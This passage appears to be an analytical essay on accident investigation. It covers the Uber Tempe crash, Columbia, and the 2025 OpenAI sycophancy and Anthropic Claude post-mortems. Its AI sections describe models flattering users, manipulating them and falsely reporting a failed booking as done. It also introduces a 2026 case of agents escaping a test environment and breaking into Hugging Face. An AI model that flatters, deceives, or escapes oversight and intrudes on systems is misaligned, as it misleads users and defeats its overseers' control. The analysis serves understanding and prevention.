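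Besides AcciMap, only Leveson's method covered all six levels in the comparison. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens because nobody enforced some limit on how the system could behave. In Tempe, the limit was that the car must not hit people even when its software was wrong. Each *controller*, whether a person, a program or an agency, can take certain actions, receives certain feedback, and works from some picture of the thing it controls.

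In CAST, the investigation method that goes with STAMP, an investigator maps the controllers and then works out why each one's actions seemed right at the time. The Tempe operator could brake, but she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had reason to expect the car to handle it. Her supervisors could discipline her, but they knew little about what she did in the car. Arizona could suspend the tests, as it did eight days after the crash, but it had never asked Uber for the information it would have needed to suspend them earlier.

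The model suits this crash because nothing in the car had broken. The software reported no faults, and Uber had deliberately designed it to discard earlier positions and to delay braking. A CAST investigation covers only the control structure the investigator has drawn, so an investigator who left Arizona out would find no fault with the state.

### Why the search ends where it does

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen argues that anyone looking for the causes of an accident needs a pragmatic stop rule. People tend to stop when they reach something familiar that seems to explain the accident, or something they know how to fix. If they want to assign responsibility, they look for a person who did something wrong and could have done otherwise.

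The operator's distraction in Tempe met all three conditions. Distracted driving is a familiar cause of crashes, companies can forbid phones, and nobody had forced her to use hers. The software's failure to recognize Herzberg was less familiar and harder to remedy, yet the NTSB traced it only as far as the list of classifications.

Investigation manuals also influence where people look. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight. All eight assumed that many factors combine to produce an accident, but in a basically linear way. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that each cause then tends to become a specific problem to fix. The researchers studied the manuals' instructions, so it is uncertain how far experienced investigators depart from them.

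*What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010), based on interviews with investigators in Sweden, reports that many investigations stop at causes for which a remedy is already available. This is sensible for an investigator with a deadline, but a collection of accident reports therefore shows the problems people knew how to solve and may miss some others.

### The board's finding and the criminal case

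The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

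The NTSB ranked the operator first among the causes, but its evidence doesn't clearly support that order. It found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Volvo's simulation supports a similar claim about the car's disabled automatic braking, and Uber's supports one about the software. Asking what would have prevented the crash is therefore not enough to rank the operator first.

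The NTSB's account of automation complacency weakens the ranking further. The agency found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. If the operator's distraction was a typical effect of this, as the NTSB said, Uber should have expected it.

The board's position has some merit, though. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so the dullness of the drive does not fully explain the operator's inattention. She also knew that Uber prohibited phone use while the car was moving.

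The board addressed its six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none to test drivers. The recommendations therefore do not follow its ranking of causes. The board apparently stopped at the operator when stating a cause and at organizations when proposing changes.

According to Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*, the Tempe police reconstructed the crash to answer a narrower question, whether the collision was avoidable, and concluded that it was. This kind of inquiry concentrates on the driver because it starts from what a person at the wheel could have seen and how quickly they could have reacted.

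In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury in Maricopa County charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A criminal court needs a defendant who committed an offence, and the operator's conduct was much easier to describe as an offence than Uber's. Arizona forbids watching video while driving, but it did not require a second operator, and Uber broke no federal vehicle standard when it disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Various engineers and managers made the decisions that left the operator to manage the risk alone, and each decision had a technical or commercial reason. The Missouri board that disciplined the Hyatt Regency's engineers had a statute that made whoever sealed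 the drawings responsible for other people's work. Nobody at Uber had signed for the safety of the whole test programme, and the company had no dedicated safety manager.

### Can an organizational explanation fit any accident?

A sceptic could say that the NTSB would have found an inadequate safety culture at Uber whatever had happened, because every company has rules that people neglect and investigators look for them after a death. The board cited Uber's failure to carry out its own drug tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, although it stated that impairment of the operator was not a factor. It also criticized the lack of a fatigue programme, although it had found no evidence that she was tired. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times without killing anyone, presumably under the same safety culture for most of those trips.

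Reason himself came to worry that investigators were looking for causes too remote from the accident in time and place. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that even major accidents do not always disprove a theory of safety, because people can explain them afterwards as fitting it. An investigator can learn very little about a particular accident from a theory that can be made to fit every accident.

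Explanations that focus on individuals have no natural end either. Somebody can always ask why the operator reached for her phone, and the answer may involve boredom, working alone at night, or many uneventful laps. Rasmussen's argument implies that anyone who stops the search at the operator has also applied a stop rule.

The 50,000 earlier trips do not rule out a poor safety culture as a cause. It cannot explain why the crash happened on that particular evening, but it could have made such a crash more likely on every trip. Showing that it did would require comparing companies or states with different practices, and there is little such evidence. The NTSB recommended stricter state rules but noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules made testing safer.

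Investigators of a single accident can still separate organizational causes from general criticism by asking how each failing could have contributed to it. A second crew member might have noticed Herzberg, or objected to the television show. Regular checks of the video could have revealed the operator's phone use. Uber had good reason to make them, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB would have had a stronger case against Uber if it had not cited the missing drug tests, which have no such connection to the crash.

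Dekker (2017) counts "managerial deficiencies" as another label for human error, one that investigators can use to close an inquiry just as they once used "pilot error." Saying that Uber had an inadequate safety culture mostly describes what its managers failed to do, and doesn't explain why they thought one operator was enough.

The most useful organizational evidence in the report may be the mismatch between Uber's operator training and its software. Instructors used motorized dummies on a closed course, some of which imitated pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Yet the software had no provision for a pedestrian who intended to cross there. Uber knew about the hazard and had taught its operators to expect it, so the crash was a process failure, even though nobody has fully explained why the software took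 Herzberg for a vehicle.

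## Columbia, 2003, and why organizational lessons fade

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The crew spent 16 days in space without knowing the wing had a hole. On February 1, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the hole and melted the aluminium inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people on board.

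After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission examined how NASA handled risk. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that the organizational causes of the Challenger accident were still in place.

### A formula for small debris

Foam had been coming off the tank for years, although the shuttle's design requirements prohibited any debris that could endanger the crew. The piece that hit Columbia came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-sprayed foam near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. Fragile tiles protected most of the wing's underside from the heat of re-entry. The wing's front edge had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard but brittle composite.

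Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, an excerpt from the board's report, describes the engineers' work day by day. They saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. Analysts at Boeing worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the foam had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second.

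The analysts predicted the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates a tile. Tests had calibrated it for pieces of about three cubic inches. Their larger estimate of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The board later estimated that the foam was about 400 times their volume.

Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in calibration tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were sensible for small debris, but nobody had checked whether they held for a piece hundreds of times larger.

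The carbon panels got less attention. A similar formula, calibrated in 1984 with ice, indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Of the 15 possible strikes the engineers considered, one hit a panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that a panel could withstand a foam strike of up to 21 degrees, exactly the angle of that strike. They did no further analysis to support the judgment, although it made some of them uncomfortable.

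### Three requests for pictures

The engineers could have reduced the uncertainty by getting pictures of the wing from military cameras, which could photograph a shuttle in orbit. People at NASA and its contractors asked for pictures three times, each by a different route. On January 22 Wayne Hale, a launch manager, telephoned a Defense Department representative, and the military began planning how to take them.

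NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, had asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, and later said she had not known they wanted pictures. According to notes the board obtained, she also said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage.

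A contractor's manager told the Debris Assessment Team that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, a term most of its members could not define for the board. Only pictures could show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

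On January 24 the team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed how uncertain the results were but concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later McCormack summarized this orally for Ham's team and mentioned the uncertainty. Ham asked whether any damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he said it would. The official minutes left out the discussion.

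Columbia's managers had a better defence than those who launched Challenger. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against that launch, whereas the engineers in 2003 formally agreed that Columbia was safe to land. But Ham could have answered her question about pictures without an engineering analysis, by calling the people who were doing one.

### What the foam did to a wing panel

After the accident, many at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel. The board had the Southwest Research Institute fire foam blocks at panels taken from other shuttles, using a gas gun that had previously been used to test aircraft against bird strikes. Each block weighed 1.67 pounds and, at the test speed of 777 feet per second, carried about as much energy as a family car moving at 12 miles an hour.

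The first carbon panel cracked, though probably not badly enough to have destroyed a shuttle. The second panel, tested on July 7, 2003, was the one that the wreckage and sensor data had pointed to. The foam knocked a hole in it about 16 by 17 inches. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the damage surprised the testers and that the size of the hole raised doubts about whether the crew could have repaired it in orbit.

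The investigators had aimed and angled the block to put the greatest load on the panel, so the test shows what such a strike could do but does not reproduce Columbia's exact damage. Together with the wreckage, the test leaves little doubt about the cause.

NASA therefore did not know how the carbon composite behaved under a sudden impact. No one had measured it, and the 1984 tests had used ice because engineers then considered it the only realistic threat. This resembles a mechanism gap, but it was mostly a process failure, like Thiokol's ignorance about cold O-rings. It did not come from a well-grounded belief of the kind Downer describes, since foam had already damaged the shuttle's tiles on several flights. NASA owned the foam and the panels and could have done the decisive test years earlier.

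### Two decision histories

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the evidence. The table lists the parallels and differences that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | The joints should seal properly. | The tank should shed no dangerous debris. |
| After the first damage | Engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. | Engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. |
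| Clearest late warning | Gas got past O-rings on a cold flight in January 1985. | Foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002. |
| Why NASA discounted it | Such cold was unlikely to recur. | Such a large piece was unlikely, and the flight had ended safely. |
| Missing data | How cold affected O-ring erosion | What foam did to the wing's front edge |
| Permanent repair | In progress while flights continued | Put off until after Columbia's flight |
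| What engineers asked for | A delay | Pictures |
| What managers wanted from them | Proof of danger | Proof of danger |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them to the teleconference. | They attended the meetings and agreed. |
| Setting | 34 people in one evening, before launch | Emails and meetings over many days, after launch |
| Earlier written alarm | Years of worried memos | None that the board could find |

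The last row probably shows the most important difference. Before Challenger, some engineers had thought the joint might kill a crew. Before Columbia's last flight, hardly anyone seems to have thought foam might, because tile damage had been a routine maintenance issue since the shuttle began flying. Normalization of deviance had gone further by then, and no engineer opposed the launch as Boisjoly had opposed Challenger's.

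The board also disagreed with Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers, judging one flight at a time, did not think they were gambling. The correction is fair for the foam but fits the O-rings less well, since Boisjoly had warned his company in writing.

There are reasons for caution about the resemblance to Challenger. Diane Vaughan, whose book on Challenger supplied the idea of normalization, worked for the Columbia investigation board as a researcher and writer, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. NASA also grounded the shuttle in those years, sometimes for months, when it found bad wiring or cracks in a part of the fuel system. Under the same budget and managers, the agency could stop flying once it had classed a problem as dangerous.

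### How NASA lost the lessons

Forgetting only partly explains what happened to the reforms of 1986, because NASA was never taught some of the lessons. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that the Rogers Commission never identified some of the causes. It blamed NASA for an unrealistic flight schedule but not the White House and Congress, which set the agency's goals and budget.

NASA adopted another reform only in part. The Commission had called for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, paid for by the activities it was supposed to supervise. When a headquarters official asked NASA's most senior safety officer about military pictures, the safety officer said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

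Other reforms worked at first but did not last. Vaughan writes that it is impossible to know how much of this was ordinary forgetting, in which daily work gradually draws people's attention elsewhere, because budget cuts were undoing the changes at the same time. NASA gave more work to contractors and reduced its safety staff, expecting the contractors to take over the safety work. The board found one person holding at least three safety positions. By 2003 NASA's engineers were unfamiliar with Crater and had to rely on Boeing to interpret it.

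Schedule pressure affected particular decisions. NASA's managers wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. After the foam strike of October 2002, they set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then moved it past Columbia's flight. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would have delayed if the case for flying with foam losses turned out to be wrong. In her first recorded discussion of the foam strike on Columbia, she was mainly interested in whether that case was sound.

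Success also weakened the lessons. The shuttle flew 87 missions without a disaster between the two accidents, which was weaker evidence that the reforms had worked than it seemed. Even with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster on each flight, the shuttle would have had about a 17 percent chance of completing 87 flights in a row safely.

After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. The Columbia board remarks that replacing people gives the impression that the problem has gone with them. It also removes those who remember the accident best. Staff changes can also take away skills. The board thought that cuts to the camera teams had reduced NASA's ability to film launches, even though poor camera coverage had already hampered the Challenger inquiry.

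One of the reforms even helped to hide the danger. After Challenger, NASA began to sort problems into "in-family", meaning within its experience, and "out-of-family", so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Familiar ones then got less. A contractor at first classed the Columbia strike as out-of-family, but within days managers were comparing it to earlier foam losses, and an official at headquarters heard that it was in-family. By then, a problem could count as in-family because it had happened before, whether or not anyone had studied the danger.

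### Measuring what organizations remember

Two accidents at one agency are not enough evidence that organizations in general forget. Two groups of management researchers have tried to measure forgetting with larger samples.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression, the method statisticians had applied to the O-rings, to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterwards. The model also let the benefit of experience fade over time. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, organizations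 kept 89 percent of what they had gained from failures after a year, but only 34 percent of what they had gained from successes.

These figures suggest that knowledge gained from failure fades slowly, but a loss of 11 percent a year adds up. At a constant rate, half the knowledge is gone in about six years. The share left after *t* years is 0.89 to the power *t*, or about 14 percent after the 17 years between Challenger and Columbia. This is only an illustration, since the rate is an average over many organizations and may not stay constant.

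The study inferred knowledge from later launches rather than observing it directly, and an organization might do better after a failure because it spent more money or waited longer before flying again. Still, the contrast between failure and success fits the shuttle's history well. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai compares Columbia with the Atlantis flight of October 2002, whose foam strike led to little follow-up because the mission had succeeded. On both flights the foam came from the same part of the tank, and the main difference was where it landed.

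In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) draw on the Challenger and Columbia accidents to explain why organizations that have improved later revert. They argue that a serious error pushes an organization towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or new products. As memory of the error fades, those goals regain their appeal, and pursuing them leads to the next error.

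They then tested the idea on 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* reports that companies did more drug testing and applied for fewer patents after an error, but that the effect on safety weakened with time.

The drug companies are the real test of the theory, because it was built from the two shuttle accidents and will naturally fit them. But patents and drug tests are rough measures of a company's priorities. A firm that has just withdrawn a medicine may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, whatever its managers have learned. Eight years is also a short time in which to observe a full swing from safety to neglect and back. The evidence that attention to safety fades is better than the evidence for a regular cycle.

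One lesson may also crowd out others. *Driven to Distraction* proposes that failures blamed on human error attract so much attention that an organization has less left for other risks. It would then have fewer of those failures but more of other kinds. If this is right, an inquiry that blames the operator and looks no further could make other failures more likely, as well as being unfair to the operator.

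### A bridge disaster every thirty years

The best-known claim that engineering failures follow a regular cycle comes from the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, who noticed in 1977 that major bridge failures had occurred about thirty years apart. The Dee Bridge in England fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. A bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction in 1970.

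They argued that the first designers of a new kind of bridge are careful because they know its weaknesses, but later designers make it longer and lighter and forget what the original precautions were for. One generation of engineers replaces another in roughly thirty years.

The regular spacing comes from how the disasters were chosen. Someone who picks one famous disaster per generation will get dates about a generation apart. The list leaves out the suspension bridges that storms damaged or destroyed between 1839 and 1889, and the pattern disappears when they are included. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because three dates chosen at random between 1847 and 1970 would leave every gap at least 28 years long less than once in a thousand tries.

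Some writers extended the series to 2000 by including the Millennium Bridge, although it did not collapse. With only five or six cases, one more choice of that kind can determine whether the series fits the cycle.

Sibly and Walker's explanation is more convincing than their timetable. Moisseiff's bridge at Tacoma fits the explanation well, but engineers could make the same mistake after fifteen years or after sixty, depending on how quickly they change the design.

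### Lessons built into the hardware

Commercial aviation is the usual counterexample. Desai cites it as an industry that has learned from its failures, and says that older airlines, which have had more failures, have fewer accidents. Part of this may be selection, since an airline with a terrible record is less likely to survive to become old. But airlines have been through the same budget cuts, staff turnover and long runs of success as NASA, and their safety has not visibly risen and fallen in response.

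The compulsory redesign of the heat exchanger after the Heathrow accident suggests why. A pilot who has never heard of British Airways flight 38 benefits from it on every flight. An airline under pressure to save money might postpone a training course, but it cannot skip the redesign. Keeping investigation separate from blame also makes it easier to pass findings from one company to another. And the regulator does not depend on the airline for its budget, as NASA's safety offices depended on the programs they oversaw.

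Aviation does less well with lessons that require continuing work, such as the inspections that should have found the cracks in the plane used for Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

The shuttle program shows the same contrast within one agency. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and changed how it managed risk. No later shuttle was lost to a leaking joint, but the management changes had largely faded by 2003.

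Even hardware safeguards protect people only as long as someone remembers what they are for. The Therac-25's makers, for example, left out the interlocks that the earlier machine had.

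## Two language-model failures of 2025 explained by their makers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a *post-mortem*, an account of what had gone wrong with a product and what the company would change. OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had begun to flatter people after an update, and Anthropic explained why its chatbot Claude had given worse answers for several weeks. Both chatbots run on *language models*, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time.

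In both cases, users found that a familiar chatbot had become worse. OpenAI had changed its model's behavior through training, while Anthropic traced its problem to the hardware and software that ran its models.

### The April update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

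*Sycophancy* in a language model means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a false belief or praising poor work. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

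OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is a *reward signal*. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

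### How the changes could have combined

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of this kind of training. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e* to the power β*r*, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's false belief earn the same reward, *r*₁, and all answers that correct it earn *r*₀. Then

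odds of agreeing after training = odds before × *e*^(β(*r*₁ − *r*₀))

Agreement becomes more common if it earns more than correction, and rarer if it earns less.

Some invented numbers show how two changes could each look safe but do harm together. Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before this training, and β is 5. The primary signal scores correction one point higher than agreement. User ratings score agreement two points higher than correction, and the company gives them a weight of 0.4, which adds 0.8 in favor of agreement. A separate change cuts the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.7.

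| Change | Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.2 percent |
| User ratings added | −0.2 | 8 percent |
| Primary signal weakened | −0.7 | 0.7 percent |
| Both | +0.1 | 29 percent |

Training still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start if either change is made alone, but more sycophantic if both are made. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so only its tests of the combined model could have caught an effect like this one. The company has not published its real weights, and the example shows only that its explanation is possible.

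### Good scores and uneasy testers

The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an *A/B test*, in which the company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users with this version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

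OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted its favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) emphasizes that failed safety tests blocked a launch but concerns about a model's personality did not.

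The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the check had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, the company overruled a specific warning about sycophancy and could have tested for it before the release.

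OpenAI's decision resembles the Challenger teleconference, where an engineer's impression counted for little without data to support it. OpenAI's managers did have data, and it was probably accurate. Users liked the new version, at least in a short trial, but that was a poor measure of whether it was good for them.

### What researchers already knew

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had warned in 2021 that training on human approval could produce sycophantic models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the behaviour in five chatbots from three companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In one experiment, they answered a chatbot's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and an early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. In another, they asked for comments on poems and arguments, and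 got more positive comments when they claimed to like the text or to have written it. They published their tests, so anyone could have used them.

Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed ticket booking had succeeded. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such answers, a model learned to recognize those users and behaved well with everyone else.

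OpenAI failed largely because it had not built what it knew about sycophancy into its process for approving launches. Overruling the testers was also a process failure.

A launch test comparing the old and new versions on a few dozen bad business ideas would probably have caught the problem. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, doubted in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that a launch test would have worked. Williams and colleagues give a reason for this doubt, since their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training. But those models had learned to be selective, whereas the April version flattered ordinary users so openly that they complained right away.

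Nobody could have calculated how much flattery a given weight on user ratings would produce. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the scoring model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Researchers still disagree about where the behaviour comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. The models already deferred to claims in a question before they were trained as assistants, but the habit of dropping a correct answer when a user objects mostly appeared after that training.

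Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings. In one collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of a pair 15.8 percent of the time and the less agreeable 14.3 percent of the time. The largest gap in any collection was about 11 points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. This is relevant to ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI thought had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

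Engineers' inability to predict how much flattery would result doesn't excuse the launch. In April 2025, they had good reason to expect that rewarding approval would encourage flattery, and they could have measured the amount in the finished model.

### Where OpenAI's account stops

OpenAI's post-mortem covers only one update and describes the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. In March he had also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

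The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it alone cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Removing the update solved the problem OpenAI had defined, but much of the behaviour remained.

### Three faults in running Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate, overlapping faults.

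| Fault | Began | Claude models affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from September 4 |
| Servers had a wrong setting | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change withdrawn by September 2 |
| A compiler error corrupted the choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Change withdrawn from September 4 |

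The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long texts, of up to a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16 percent. The system tended to send a user's follow-up questions to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

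The wrong setting affected servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that did not belong. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious errors.

The compiler error involved the software that chooses each token. A language model calculates a probability for every candidate token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. A *compiler* translates this software into instructions for the chip.

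In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps used more precise numbers than others, so the token ranked most probable could differ between steps. In late August they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits had hidden a bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The approximation should have affected only the least likely candidates, but because of a compiler error it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which turned out to be fast enough.

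### Why the faults took weeks to find

Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. With the compiler error, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

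The company's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. At first, the routing fault would have affected only about eight questions in a test of 1,000 sent through the public service. If a model normally answers 80 percent of such questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by more than a percentage point, or over ten questions, so eight spoiled answers would not have stood out.

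Judged by the same questions as the earlier accidents, this was an ordinary engineering problem and a process failure. Misdirected requests, wrong settings and rounding errors are familiar in large computer systems. Even the compiler's own engineers had apparently not known about the compiler error, but explaining it did not require a new theory. Anthropic's remedies were also ordinary: more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the live service, and better debugging tools.

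The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Anthropic had an easier job in one respect, because its engineers could run the token-selection code on an ordinary processor and check the TPU's wrong result against the correct one. OpenAI had no equivalent reference for how warm its model should be.

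### What outsiders could not check

Each company investigated itself and decided what to publish. OpenAI released no reward weights, test scores or A/B results, so outsiders cannot retrace its reasoning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries support the main points of OpenAI's account and give a simpler cause, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their evidence did not depend on what OpenAI published, but much of it comes from what employees remembered months later, after they knew how the update had turned out.

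Testing by outsiders also has limits. When Anthropic evaluated GPT-4o and other OpenAI models in 2025, it used the versions offered to software developers. It warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and safety filters.

Anthropic's percentages likewise come from its own records. The company does not explain why the servers for long texts gave worse answers to short requests. It could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, so it is uncertain whether that model was affected. Users cannot verify Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

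Both companies gave explanations that were less embarrassing than the alternatives. Anthropic blamed a bug rather than a decision to save money on computing, and OpenAI blamed trusting users' ratings too much rather than pursuing growth. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its explanation is false. There is more reason to doubt that OpenAI's is complete, because its employees described daily return rates as an important measure of success when the company chose the April update.

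## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack into software. Agents running on those models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a long task without step-by-step instructions. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended.

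OpenAI's technical report came out on August 26. So did *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI.

### From a note to a break-in

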